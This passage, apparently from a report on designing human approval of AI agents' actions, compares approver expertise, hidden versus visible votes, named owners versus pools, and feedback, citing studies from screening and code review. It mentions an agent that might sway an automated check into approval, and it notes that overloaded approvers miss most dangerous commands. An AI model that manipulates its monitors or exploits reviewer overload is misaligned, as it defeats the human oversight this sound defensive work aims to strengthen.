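A precise question may achieve that. The Canadian nurses caught far more identity errors when their checklist specifically told them to check the patient's identity. An approver can compare a wristband with a chart in seconds, but needs expertise to work out everything a command might affect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, 57% of the defects met by self-rated advanced programmers got fixed, compared with 17% for beginners. Those groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable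 difference. An organisation should therefore choose approvers who know the system at risk, even if they seldom use agents.

Dividing the questions among approvers can also leave gaps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a clearer statement of consequences did not help people catch violations that depended on several intermediate steps. If each approver examines a different step, nobody may notice that the steps are harmful together, so one approver needs to review the whole sequence.

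### Hidden or visible votes

The best evidence for hiding approvers' votes from each other comes from breast screening, where two readers check each mammogram. Hiding the first reader's verdict from the second was associated with better detection in the Netherlands, where one reader alone could call a woman back for more tests. It made no clear difference in England, where a third opinion settled disagreements. Hidden votes therefore seem most useful when a single objection is enough to decide the outcome.

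This finding applies only partly to people approving AI actions. Radiologists read images they have trained for years to interpret, while an approver may have seconds to judge an unfamiliar command. Cymek's laboratory results on blinding are also mixed.

Votes are easy to hide in software. The nurses in Sydney had to stand side by side and keep quiet, but approvers of AI actions usually work at separate screens. The system can send each request to both approvers at once and hide their votes until both are in. Each approver then also sees requests the other has rejected, so receiving a request doesn't reveal how the other voted. The main drawback is that people spend time on actions a colleague has already blocked, and urgent requests have to wait for the slower approver.

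Approvers who cannot see each other's votes still read what the agent wrote. Anthropic's automated check receives only the user's instructions and the agent's exact commands. The company hides the agent's messages and the results of its actions so that the agent cannot influence the check to approve something. When the company included that material, the check did worse on a set of real cases. Human approvers may need more context than the check does, but they could look at the command and record a first verdict before reading the agent's reasons. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar step, but they did not test any of their proposals.

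Approval systems may also need to hide the result of an automated check from approvers. Students who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked missed more of the defects it had overlooked than students who worked without one, even though they seemed to search just as thoroughly. An approver who sees that a command has passed the automated check might likewise read it less attentively.

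### A named owner or a pool

If any two members of a team may approve an action, each can leave the work to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Meta's trial showed that naming one reviewer gets code changes through review sooner. The trial did not count defects, so it doesn't show whether named reviewers check more carefully.

A pool has another weakness when the first two approvals are enough. Suppose one member in seven reads commands properly and takes five minutes, while the rest approve within seconds. The action will usually have both approvals before the careful member finishes reading. The quickest members then make the decision, however many careful people are in the pool. Naming two approvers in advance avoids this race. So does a minimum waiting time during which any member can object, although careful members may not bother to look if they expect somebody else to.

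*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a named person should make the decision, with automated monitoring directing that person's attention. It also notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people who review an AI system's suggestions apply to agents that act by themselves. Research on designated owners has begun with AI agents rather than people. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) looks for diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents, some with a designated safety lead. An AI agent has no career to lose, so the results may have little bearing on human approvers.

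Names also let an organisation tell approvers how well they did, and expecting that feedback stopped loafing in the Berlin monitoring experiments. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received the results, so practice could explain some or all of that rise. An organisation could test the effect of feedback by giving it to half of its approvers and planting the same test commands for both halves.

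A named owner can get too many requests to review carefully. If an organisation names its best engineer for every risky action, that engineer soon has more than 50 requests in a session. Beyond that point, Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in 20. The organisation would need to name different owners for different systems, with a deputy for each, and stop sending an owner new requests once they reach a daily limit.
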